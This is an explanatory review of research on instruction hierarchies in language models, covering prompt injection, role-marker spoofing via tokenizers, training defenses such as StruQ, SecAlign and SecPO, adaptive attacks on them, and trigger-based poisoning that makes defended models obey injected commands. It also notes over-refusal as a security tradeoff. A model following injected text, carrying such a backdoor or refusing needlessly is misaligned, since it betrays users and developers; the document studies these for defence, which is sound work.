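# Can a learned privilege hierarchy survive attackers who influence its training data?

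## What is a learned privilege hierarchy, and which parts of it can an attacker reach?

A language model working as an assistant reads instructions from an application's developer, requests from a user, and web pages, files and emails returned by software tools. Training teaches the model to give these sources different amounts of authority. In this privilege hierarchy, also called the instruction hierarchy, the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the model should use text from tools as information without following instructions in it. The hierarchy is learned in the sense that training stores it in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and no separate program checks each request against it. Someone who can influence the training may therefore be able to influence the ranking.

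The ranking is meant to prevent prompt injection, in which a model follows text in a low-authority input as an instruction. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, gives the example of an email assistant that can read, send and forward messages. The user asks it to read the latest email, which proposes a meeting at ten. The email then tells the assistant to disregard its earlier instructions and forward the entire inbox to the sender, and the assistant obeys. The confirmed real-world cases listed in *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) include EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract data without the user clicking on anything.

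A human secretary can see whether a request came from the boss or a stranger, but a model receives everything as tokens, units about the size of a word or part of one. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that instructions, questions, tool calls and tool results all arrive in a single stream. Without labels, the model could infer who sent what only from wording and position.

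The labels are called roles. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists five: system for messages from OpenAI, developer for messages from the application's builder, user for messages from the end user, assistant for the model's output, and tool for whatever a program returns.

### From messages to tokens

The software around the model starts with a list of messages, each with a role and some content. A chat template is the set of rules that turns this list into one stream. Keshwani reproduces a template, three lines of code long, that loops over the messages. For each message, it writes an opening marker, the name of the role, a line break, the content, and a closing marker. In the format that Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* documents, the stream ends with one more opening marker and the word "assistant". The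 model continues from there, so whatever it writes becomes the assistant's message.

Both markers are reserved tokens (also called special or control tokens), which are vocabulary entries that developers keep for the chat template alone. The role name is usually an ordinary token, the same one that stands for the word "user" in any other sentence. A model can therefore use a simple and reliable method, described by Edelman and colleagues, to find out who sent a piece of text: it looks back to the nearest reserved token and reads the role name that follows. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, needs only two layers to do this.

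The method works only if outsiders cannot produce reserved tokens, and that depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Willison (2024) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. By default, Hugging Face's widely used software library turns the typed-out marker for the assistant's role into the single reserved token number 32001, so a stranger's email containing those characters could start a genuine new message in the conversation. Changing one setting turns the same characters into six ordinary tokens, which still look like a marker and can still fool the model. Willison adds that many implementations get this wrong.

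Software places the role markers, and the model learns what they mean through training. Under the Model Spec, the application sets every role, and the model never generates one. Developers may even send assistant messages that the model did not write. A role label therefore records what the software did with a piece of text, and it is only as accurate as the software. Token 32001 is a number with no built-in authority, and its effect depends on the training examples that contained it. That is why OpenAI warns users of gpt-oss, its family of models with downloadable weights, that the models will not work correctly outside their own chat format.

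Wallace and colleagues compared the models of their day to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, the state with full access to the machine. The comparison is a good one, but a learned privilege hierarchy falls short of the protection a processor provides. The processor checks the mode whenever a program attempts a privileged operation, and no wording in a file can change the outcome. A model makes no such check and has only a tendency, which may be strong or weak, to treat text after one marker differently from text after another.

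Some of the examples behind that tendency are deliberate, but *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that others are there by accident. Modern training sets are full of chat logs and agent records in which a model almost always obeys the system message, and a new model trained on them learns to do the same. If that is right, a lot of data that nobody wrote to teach the hierarchy can still strengthen or weaken it.

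### Where the ranking came from

OpenAI released its chat markup, ChatML, in March 2023 alongside the ChatGPT API (Rickard 2023, *ChatML and the ChatGPT API*). ChatML separated messages, which does not by itself rank them. A year later, Wallace and colleagues reported that models still often gave an application's instructions the same priority as text from strangers. They ranked system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on generated conflicts between these levels. For most conflicts, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the conflicting lower-ranked instruction. StruQ and SecAlign pursue the same goal with different training methods.

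Wallace and colleagues distinguished aligned instructions from misaligned ones, because a model that ignored every low-ranked instruction would be safe from injection but not very useful. If a developer has set up a bot to sell cars, the bot should comply when a user asks it to speak Spanish, since that fits its purpose, but not when a user orders it to sell a car for a dollar.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also from OpenAI, wrote the rule for conflicts in set notation. By then the developer role had its own place between system and user. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses acceptable to the i-th role, counting from the top. At each step

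Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the system message forbids the model from revealing a PIN and the user asks for it. No response satisfies both, so the system message takes priority and the model should refuse. If the user instead asks for an answer in Spanish, the model can follow both instructions and should do so.

This formula settles conflicts, but the injected command in the opening example's email may not conflict with any other instruction. The user asked the assistant to read a message, and nobody told it to leave the rest of the inbox alone. If the instructions are taken literally, a response that reads the email and also forwards the inbox satisfies every role's instructions, so the formula allows the injected command. Blocking it requires either interpreting the user's request as ruling out anything the user didn't ask for, or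 giving tool text no authority from the start.

OpenAI's Model Spec does the second. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. System, developer and user instructions follow in that order, and then guidelines, which context alone is enough to override. Tool messages, the assistant's own messages and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction gives them some. For example, a user might ask the assistant to follow the steps on a company wiki page. If an attacker has tampered with the page, OpenAI wants the model to notice that the steps look wrong and ask before acting. The ranking therefore leaves a good deal to the model's judgement. Some of its boundaries are also unmarked. When a user pastes an article into a message without quotation marks, no reserved token shows where the user's words stop and the article's begin.

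OpenAI published a newer version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and introduced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and found the chain of command essentially the same. However, the rule on controlling side effects, such as sent emails and deleted files, moved from root to user level, where a user can explicitly waive it. The practical difference may be small, but an attacker now has slightly more to gain by impersonating the user.

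Other companies have similar rankings that differ in detail. Anthropic's hierarchy for its Claude models is explicitly non-strict, according to He and colleagues. Anthropic's interface also delivers tool results in separate blocks inside user messages, whereas OpenAI's gives them a separate message type. Damianakis and Psounis summarised several vendors' documents and found that vendors rank the assistant's earlier turns differently. In their summary, web pages, tool outputs and uploaded files rank lowest and have no authority.

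### Where an attacker can get in

Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data to change how the trained model behaves. It can affect every conversation the model has afterwards, whereas a prompt injection acts on the conversation that contains it. The attacker may want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a string or pattern the attacker has picked. For example, an email assistant with a backdoor might ignore commands in all emails except those that contain a particular phrase. Poisoning can also weaken the privilege hierarchy on all inputs, a cruder attack that ordinary tests would probably catch sooner.

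Researchers usually score these attacks by attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. A low rate can understate the risk from repeated attempts. In two public competitions whose entries Damianakis and Psounis collected, only about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their objective, but an attacker with a hundred independent tries at that rate would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The rate can also be low because the model refuses the task regardless of the rank of the source requesting it. Edelman and colleagues therefore measured how often a model carries out the same malicious task when the real user asks for it. If it refuses the user too, its refusal of the injected version is no evidence that it distinguishes the user's instructions from injected ones.

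Attackers differ in what they can reach. The table is ordered by stage, from pretraining to daily use. Pretraining is the model's first training, on a very large text corpus. Post-training then uses instructions, preferences and rewards to turn the model into an assistant.

| Place of influence | What an attacker could change there | Who typically has access |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Associations that the model forms before it learns its roles | Anyone who can publish or edit pages that a developer's crawler collects, though the developer decides which pages to keep |
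| Post-training data | The examples and rewards that teach the ranking itself | The developer's staff and contractors, suppliers of outside datasets, and users whose conversations or ratings the developer reuses |
| A later fine-tuning set | The weights of a finished model, including what it learned about rank | The company or person adapting the model, and whoever wrote the data they use |
| Tokenizer or template file | Where markers go, which strings become reserved tokens, and what extra text enters under a trusted role | For a hosted model, the provider's engineers; for a downloadable one, its publisher, anyone who uploads an altered copy, and the operator |
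| Text read at run time | Content under a low-authority role, but neither the weights nor the template | Users, through their own messages; outsiders, through emails, web pages, documents and tool results |

Nearly anyone can reach the last row. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, and a Google measurement that found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. The first row is almost as easy to reach, because a web page that an assistant reads today may be in a training corpus next year. A backdoor attacker normally needs access to two rows, one of the upper ones to plant the behaviour and another to deliver the trigger at run time. An email may be enough to deliver the trigger.

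### What it would mean to survive

The mildest demand on a privilege hierarchy is that the model rank its sources correctly on ordinary inputs, when nobody is trying to fool it. Current models do this well, but that is poor evidence that they can resist attacks. Edelman and colleagues gave models small office tasks, such as reading an email and adding the meeting in it to a calendar, and every model made the right tool call more than 95% of the time. When they hid a forged user message in the text that the first tool returned, the attack worked more than 95% of the time against every model except Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it worked 72.5% of the time.

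An adaptive attack is harder to withstand than a fixed one because the attacker knows the defence and can learn from each failure. Guo and colleagues had human testers attack OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini in this way. The model's robustness rose from 63.8% to 88.2% after additional hierarchy training, but the hierarchy still failed in nearly 12% of cases.

Those testers were searching for weaknesses that training had left by accident, whereas an attacker who has planted a trigger already knows what it is. Even a five-token trigger, from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, is one of 10²⁵ possible strings, so testers who try strings at random will almost never hit it. The model can therefore do well on ordinary inputs and hold out against skilled people who don't know the trigger, yet still obey an email that contains it.

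## How well does the hierarchy hold when its training data is clean?

Measuring the damage from poisoning requires knowing how often a privilege hierarchy fails without it. Training data is clean if no outsider has chosen any of the examples. Clean data still contains attacks, because developers write simulated injections into it to train the model to ignore them.

### StruQ and SecAlign

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2025), short for "structured queries", describes an early and simple method. The application sends its instruction and its data through two separate channels, and ordinary software called a front-end joins them. The front-end puts one reserved token before the instruction, another before the data, and a third where the model's response should begin. It also deletes any reserved tokens it finds in the data (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025, *May I have your Attention?*).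 An email that passes through this filter can therefore contain text that looks like a reserved token, but not a real one.

The filter works regardless of what the model has learned, but the model still has to learn what the markers mean. Chen and colleagues took an ordinary set of instructions with good responses and added examples in which the data contains an instruction of its own. The good response to those examples answers only the real instruction. They then used supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights to make the given responses more probable. If x is the whole input, injection included, and g is the good response, training minimises

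L = −log p(g | x),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the response.

Handwritten injections almost never work on a StruQ model, but optimised ones often do. The standard optimised attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's weights to search for a string of tokens that makes the injected instruction succeed. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) reports that the strongest optimised attacks it tested succeeded 27% of the time against StruQ versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct and 45% of the time against those of Llama3-8B-Instruct. Without any defence, the rates were 89% and 97%.

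The SecAlign paper attributes the remaining weakness to StruQ's loss, the quantity that training minimises, because it includes only the good response. A language model with a vocabulary of V tokens can write Vᴸ different responses of length L, so making the good one more probable may barely affect the probability of the response the attacker wants. The same kind of loss would be enough for an image classifier with ten labels, since raising the probability of one label lowers the rest.

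SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of responses. In the paper's example, the instruction asks for a Python function, and the data reads "Determine whether a number is prime. Do dinosaurs exist?" The second sentence is the injection. The good response, g, is a function that tests for primes, and the bad response, b, is that dinosaurs are extinct. Nobody has to write or label these examples by hand, because the injected question and its answer come from another item in the same dataset. The loss is a standard one called direct preference optimisation (DPO):

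L = −log σ( β log [p(g | x) / p₀(g | x)] − β log [p(b | x) / p₀(b | x)] ).

Here p₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, so each fraction measures how far training has moved the model on one response. The constant β, which is 0.1 in the paper, scales that movement, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start both fractions equal 1 and their logarithms are 0, which gives σ(0) = 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Suppose training then lowers the log probability of the dinosaur response by 20 and leaves the other response unchanged. The expression inside σ becomes 2, σ(2) is 0.88, and the loss falls to 0.13. The comparison with the frozen copy also helps keep the model close to its original behaviour. Models trained with a simpler loss that lacks this comparison tend to produce incoherent text.

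The strongest optimised attacks succeeded 1% of the time against the SecAlign version of Mistral and 8% of the time against that of Llama. Handwritten attacks never succeeded against any of the five models tested. These results were excellent, but the test was narrow, with 208 short tasks and an injection that always asked the model to print the same word.

### When a model learns position instead of rank

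A larger test showed that SecAlign could make a model much worse at ordinary tasks. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and ran the result on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a simulated assistant uses tools for banking, travel, email and workplace chat. The original model completed 59.8% of the ordinary tasks, and the SecAlign version completed 6.2%. The SecAlign version's attack success rate was 0%, but a model that completes so few tasks would rarely carry out an attacker's instructions either.

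SecAlign always placed its simulated injections at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. This rule agreed with the hierarchy on the training examples. In AgentDojo, however, a system message full of instructions comes first and the user's request follows it, so the model ignored the user and returned an empty response. Besides position, models also rely on writing style as a substitute for the role label.

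Meta-SecAlign makes two changes. It places about half of the injections at the beginning of the data, so the label is a more reliable cue than position. It also trains on responses the model itself wrote before the defensive training. The model's response to the clean input serves as the good example, and its response to the injection alone serves as the bad one. With both changes, the 70-billion-parameter model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks. Leaving out either the random position or the self-written responses, which were replaced with an older model's, reduced this to 15.5%. Using responses from GPT-5, a much stronger model, raised attack success on SEP, another benchmark, from 4.0% to 36.2%, possibly because the model then spent its training imitating GPT-5's style.

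On the newer Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign cut attack success from 26.7% to 2.2% on AgentDojo and from 98.9% to 6.4% on SEP. The starting rates differ so much partly because the benchmarks use different attacks and success criteria. An AgentDojo attack succeeds only if the assistant carries out a malicious tool call. SEP adds a harmless extra request to a text-processing task, tries six ways of presenting it, and counts the attack as successful if any of them works.

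Several commercial models do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second. In the same paper, Gemini 3 Pro followed injections in 2.3% of AgentDojo cases and 74.6% of SEP cases, and GPT-5 did so in 0.2% and 52.6%. One explanation is that these models are better at detecting dangerous actions than at identifying where a request came from. That would matter little for preventing data theft, but low rates of following malicious requests would then overstate how well the models have learned the hierarchy.

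### Reinforcement learning on IH-Challenge

SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign train on injections prepared in advance. For IH-Challenge, Guo and colleagues had another model write new attacks throughout training. Each task has a high-ranked instruction, such as a rule never to reveal a password, a blank low-ranked message, and a short Python program that checks whether a response obeys the instruction. An attacker model without safety training writes the low-ranked message, tests it against the current version of the model being trained (the defender), and revises it until it runs out of tries. The defender then answers the final message several times, the program grades the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the successful ones more likely. As the defender improves, the attacker has to write stronger attacks.

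The tasks are deliberately easy apart from the conflict, so a failure usually means that the model followed the wrong source. Grading with programs also avoids the need for a second model, which the defender might learn to fool. One group of tasks discourages the model from refusing too much. It includes harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the developer has said is not secret, and refusal counts as failure. When Guo and colleagues removed this group, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the model's helpfulness score on safety-related requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

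The full training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections, robustness rose from 44% to 100%. The score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%, and graders liked the model's answers to ordinary chat requests slightly less.

The trained model was still vulnerable despite a perfect score on a fixed set of attacks. The human testers mentioned earlier beat it in nearly 12% of cases while competing for a shared bounty, usually $510 for each combination of model and task type. Having a second copy of the model check each answer for violations lowered their success rate to 7.1%. An attacker model trained against a frozen copy of the defender also succeeded more often as its training went on.

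### Attacks that adapt to the defence

GCG had low success rates against SecAlign because its search missed strings that defeat the defence. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) built a stronger search using checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. Early checkpoints are nearly as vulnerable as the original model, and later ones are harder to attack. Their audit starts with an early checkpoint and uses each successful attack as the starting point for the next. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 6% of 50 samples against the SecAlign version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and giving it as many steps as the audit hardly helped. The audit succeeded on as many as 96% of samples against SecAlign models.

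Normally only the developer has the checkpoints, but Yang and colleagues found two ways to attack without them. An attacker who has the weights of both the original and the defended model can blend them to make substitute checkpoints. This method had a 90% success rate on 20 samples. An attacker without the target's weights can run the audit on a similar model and reuse the string it finds. A string found on a SecAlign version of Llama-3 worked 63.9% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a separately released model based on Llama-3.1. Strings found on Mistral and Qwen models did not transfer to it at all.

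Pandya and colleagues designed an attack that targets attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier token influences what the model computes next. Their attack searches for text that shifts the model's attention onto the injected instruction and away from everything else, whereas GCG searches for text that makes the attacker's preferred output more probable. The attention-based attack succeeded 75% of the time against the SecAlign version of Mistral and 57% against that of Llama-3. It requires full access to the weights, so it mainly threatens models that anyone can download.

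An attacker also doesn't necessarily need the model's weights. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested attacks on 12 published defences, including StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. The automated attacks propose a text, score the model's response, and use the score to write the next text. Some versions use gradients from the weights, but the search and reinforcement-learning versions can work from the model's outputs alone. Success rates exceeded 90% for most of the 12 defences, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. Against two defences that rely on careful prompting, success rates rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with the adaptive search. More than 500 people also took part in an online attack competition, and as a group they succeeded in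 every scenario.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could fail, not how much effort each failure would take. That assumption is right for testing a claim of security, but it leaves open whether training can make attacks rare or difficult enough for the training to be useful in practice.

### SecPO and adversarial training

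The best published answer so far is Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, which changes both the loss and the training attacks. The change to the loss concerns the frozen copy, p₀. DPO discourages the model from moving far from that copy's behaviour on injected inputs, but the copy has had no defensive training and obeys injections. A better reference would behave like the original model on clean inputs and would respond to an injected input as if the injection were absent. No such model exists. During training, however, the developer knows what the input looked like before the injection, and can find out how the ideal model would respond by giving the frozen copy the clean version, x′. The new loss is

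L = −log σ( β log [p(g | x) / p₀(g | x′)] − β log [p(b | x) / p₀(b | x′)] ).

In the earlier example, x still contains the question about dinosaurs, but the frozen copy now receives only the sentence about prime numbers. It gives the dinosaur response a tiny probability, so the loss becomes small only when the trained model also makes that response very improbable. The change matters most for examples where the injection strongly influences the undefended model, since those most need correcting.

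The second change is adversarial training, in which the model is trained on attacks written against it. For each example, an attacker model writes injections, the model in training responds, and a judge model scores how close each attempt came to succeeding. After 240 attempts, the strongest injection goes into the training data. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs. Chen and colleagues then reused the injections to train Qwen3.6-27B, which took seven hours on eight GPUs.

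The table gives attack success rates for that model. DTaP is a set of 1,838 harder agent tasks with fixed injections. The adaptive attacks use methods absent from training, and a case counts as a success for the attacker if any of the allowed attempts succeeds.

| Test on Qwen3.6-27B | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, fixed attacks | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
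| SEP, adaptive search, up to 800 attempts | 100.0% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| SEP, trained attacker model, 10 attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, adaptive search, up to 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP, fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

(Meta-SecAlign's SEP rate is 2.9% here, not 6.4%, probably because the SecPO tests used a stricter rule for what counts as success.)

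Fixed attacks can make a defense look stronger than it is, as the Meta-SecAlign column shows. On AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign stopped most of the fixed attacks but almost none of the adaptive ones. SecPO with adversarial training made both kinds succeed less often, and the model completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In the adaptive search on SEP, adversarial training with the old loss lowered the attack success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and SecPO's new loss lowered it further to 13.3%.

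SecPO defends well against the attack search by Nasr and colleagues. The adaptive AgentDojo test reproduces that search, and one of its original authors confirmed the reproduction. The search succeeded in seven of 80 cases (8.8%), but the sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.6% to 17.2%.

The defence has not yet been shown to stop attacks that use the model's weights. Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot obtain the weights, and they tested two weight-based attacks only on the smaller Llama model. GCG succeeded 5.8% of the time, and an attack based on imitation markers succeeded 10.6% of the time. SecAlign had also looked safe when tested with GCG, and they ran neither the checkpoint audit nor the attention-based attack. The blending version of the audit needs only the weights of the defended Qwen model and its undefended counterpart, and they have published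 both. They think a simple filter can catch weight-based attacks because these attacks produce gibberish. That may be true of GCG, but other methods can search for readable text, and a filter would be a defence outside the hierarchy.

The attacks that still succeed often look like part of the user's task. In one DTaP case, the user asked the assistant to repair a Python environment. According to the project's README file, the tests would pass only if the assistant also wrote and ran a piece of insecure code. The assistant repaired the environment and ran the insecure code. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP, it completed both the user's task and the attacker's. The rule for conflicts doesn't cover these cases, because an extra step need not contradict anything the user said.

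### Commercial models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also defend their models, but they keep their methods largely secret. Chen and colleagues ran the adaptive AgentDojo search against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It succeeded in 11.3% of cases against GPT-5.5, close to the rate for the much smaller SecPO model, and in 90.0% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The GPT-5.5 result shows that a commercial model can resist these attacks fairly well, but OpenAI may combine several defences, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the learned hierarchy.

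Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted DTaP's fixed attacks better than GPT-5.5 or SecPO did. The attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time against Claude and 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5. But Claude completed fewer of the users' tasks while under attack, 58.2% compared with 71.2% for GPT-5.5. It also scored lower on a separate benchmark without attacks, and Chen and colleagues attributed much of that gap to unnecessary refusals. Some of its security may therefore come from general caution rather than from telling sources apart. All three companies reported further progress with newer models in 2026, but Chen and colleagues do not consider prompt injection solved.

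### What a low rate is worth

A hierarchy trained on clean data can make attacks rarer and more expensive. Successful attacks on the SecPO model took 227 attempts and cost $34.90 on average, compared with 109 attempts and $5.92 for Meta-SecAlign. The added expense would discourage casual attackers, but $35 is little to pay for access to a company's inbox. The price is also likely to fall. With cheaper attacker and judge models, Chen and colleagues can now run the whole 80-case test for less than $200, even if every attack fails.

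Whether 8.8% is low enough depends on who is attacking and how many targets they have. If the test cases were typical, an attacker with a hundred similar targets could expect to get through to about nine. The rate also has no proven upper limit. It comes from particular searches for attacks, and SecAlign seemed secure until someone used a better search.

Planting a trigger in Meta-SecAlign's training data would mostly save an attacker the work of searching for a successful attack, since an outsider who has never touched that data can already succeed in 63 of the 80 AgentDojo cases, given enough attempts. Poisoning would help far more against a model trained like SecPO, because it might restore access that searching rarely finds. Researchers have already used backdoors to defeat both StruQ and SecAlign.

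## Can poisoned fine-tuning data create an exception to the hierarchy?

Before hierarchy training, developers usually fine-tune a model on general instruction data, some of which often comes from outside the company. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when that data is poisoned but the later hierarchy training is clean. This group, which is separate from the one that developed StruQ and SecAlign, ran the most direct test so far of whether a learned hierarchy can survive an attacker who influences training.

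### How the attack works

The attacker in this experiment can add a small number of examples to the instruction data but cannot change the training method or the way the developer runs the finished model. Chen and colleagues describe two ways to add these examples. The attacker can assemble a large, mostly clean dataset, poison part of it, and upload it to a public site such as Hugging Face, or sign up as one of the online workers who label examples for developers. Once the model is in use, the attacker places the trigger and an instruction on a web page and waits for someone's assistant to read it. The attacker can also type both as an ordinary user, for instance to extract a confidential system message.

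Let s be the instruction the model should follow and j an instruction injected into the data. On an input x, the attacker wants the model M to behave like this:

M(x) = response to j, if the trigger surrounds j;

M(x) = response to s, otherwise.

The model makes an exception to the hierarchy in the first case and follows it in the second. The second case includes inputs with an injection but no trigger, so the attacker loses nothing if the developer defends the model well against other people's injections.

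To plant the exception, Chen and colleagues wrote examples that contain two ordinary instructions and a response that answers only the second. The trigger, an arbitrary short phrase, appears before and after the second instruction. Both instructions are harmless, so a reviewer looking for dangerous content would find none. The examples have no separate section for untrusted data, because the model learns to distinguish instructions from such data only later, in hierarchy training. From these examples, the model learns to obey whatever the trigger surrounds. The attack depends on whether this habit carries over to text that the model should ignore under the hierarchy.

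Chen and colleagues poisoned 2% of 100,000 instruction examples and fine-tuned the pretrained models Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B on the full set. They then trained the models with StruQ or SecAlign on about 20,000 clean examples. Finally, they attacked the models with five ordinary kinds of handwritten injection and with the trigger.

### What the trigger changed

In the phishing test, the model answers a question using a retrieved document that contains an injected instruction to output only a link to a phishing site. The attack succeeds if the link appears in the response. After SecAlign training, no ordinary injection succeeded more than 0.4% of the time on any of the three models. The injected instruction succeeded between 97.8% and 98.2% of the time when the trigger surrounded it. With StruQ instead of SecAlign, the trigger worked in 96.4% to 100% of cases.

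The table gives attack success rates after SecAlign training for all four tests. The first number in each cell is for the most successful ordinary injection, and the second is for the triggered one.

| What the injection asks for | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phishing link | 0.4% → 97.8% | 0.4% → 97.8% | 0.0% → 98.2% |
| An advertisement | 1.8% → 100% | 1.8% → 50.0% | 1.4% → 100% |
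| The answer to a simple question | 0.0% → 99.4% | 0.6% → 98.1% | 0.0% → 90.0% |
| A password in the system message | 9.6% → 60.6% | 55.8% → 63.5% | 11.5% → 59.1% |

The password test is the hardest for the attacker, because the system message explicitly forbids the model from revealing the password. The trigger still raised the attack's success rate to about 60% on Qwen and Llama. It added little on Mistral, where the hierarchy was already weak and ordinary injections extracted the password more than half the time.

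SecAlign training removed a large part of the exception only in the advertising test on Mistral. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of the SecAlign training examples resembled requests for advertisements, and that Mistral's properties may also have contributed.

A developer running standard checks would have had little reason to worry about these models. They scored at most 0.5% lower than models without the backdoor on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. After SecAlign training, they also resisted ordinary injections in three of the four tests.

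The exception seems to change whose instructions a model follows without removing its other limits. When a triggered instruction told the models to insult the user, the poisoned Qwen model did so and the poisoned Llama model refused. This is only one example per model, but it suggests an attacker may still have to get past the model's refusals.

Users might also notice the attack. In tests without any defence, the backdoored models answered the user's own question less than 1% of the time when the trigger was present. Someone who asks about a museum and gets only a link may become suspicious. Users have less to notice when an assistant sends emails and edits files in the background.

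### Why clean hierarchy training can miss the exception

The experiment shows that the exception survives but does not establish why. A likely explanation starts from the loss. StruQ and SecAlign use different formulas, but both add up a penalty ℓ over the examples in the hierarchy dataset H:

L(θ) = Σ ℓ(x, θ), for all x in H,

where θ stands for the model's weights. None of these examples contains the trigger. Imagine two models that respond identically to every input without the trigger, and suppose that only one of them has the exception. Their losses are exactly equal, so nothing in the loss favours the model without the exception. The frozen copy in SecAlign's loss doesn't help either, because it is a copy of the poisoned model.

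Clean training could still remove the exception by accident. The same weights produce the model's responses to triggered and untriggered injections, so training the model to ignore untriggered ones may also make it ignore triggered ones. Triggered behaviour changes only if the training generalises in this way. This explanation is not an experimental finding, but it fits the result for Mistral and advertisements, because less generalisation was needed if the training examples already resembled the attack.

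Hierarchy training can leave the same kind of gap without any poisoned data. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign-70B with delayed injections, in which an instruction in a tool result tells the model to wait and a later, harmless user message triggers the attack. Ordinary injections succeeded in 0.0% of about 2,000 AgentDojo episodes, while delayed ones succeeded 11.8% of the time. All of these failures occurred at the later message, when the malicious instruction was already in the conversation history. Meta-SecAlign's training covers only single exchanges.

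Other experiments give mixed evidence on how well clean training removes backdoors in general. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work by Cao and colleagues on backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. One round of renewed safety training made backdoors with short triggers nearly useless, while those with long triggers survived several rounds. The proposed reason is that a short trigger barely changes the model's internal representation of a harmful request, so training it to refuse the plain request also affects the triggered one. But the trigger that survived SecAlign was short, so length alone cannot explain which backdoors survive.

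*Thought-Transfer* (2026) tested poison that targeted a 3-billion-parameter model's step-by-step reasoning. Preference training on 10,000 clean maths examples then lowered the attack success rate but left it above 50%. The model also became worse at ordinary problems.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. They instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to speak German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all for a user with the same name. A model fine-tuned on those lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users by a copy without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered 72% of questions in German if the question mentioned the name, and none if it did not.

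Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always contain both the task and the name, so a model cannot tell which of them goes with German, and training mostly credits the task. The clean lists rule the task out, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple regression model, in which the strength of the learned backdoor is

S = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qm)).

Here n is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how strongly training discourages reliance on the task and the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

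Clean hierarchy examples look a lot like the matched kind. Each shows an injected instruction, no trigger, and a response that ignores the injection, so a poisoned model could learn from them that injections fail unless the trigger is present. The evidence doesn't yet show that this happened to the StruQ and SecAlign models, though, because Clarke and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean data in a single round of training, whereas these models received hierarchy training after the poison. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a related, more general problem in which common remedies can hide bad behaviour on ordinary prompts but leave it in place for prompts that resemble the original training data.

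### How many poisoned examples the attack needs

Two per cent of this dataset is 2,000 examples. Chen and colleagues repeated the phishing test on Qwen2-7B with less poisoned data. At 0.5%, or 500 examples, the attack worked about as well as before. At 0.1%, or 100 examples, it succeeded only about 70% of the time before any hierarchy training, and StruQ then cut the rate to about 7%.

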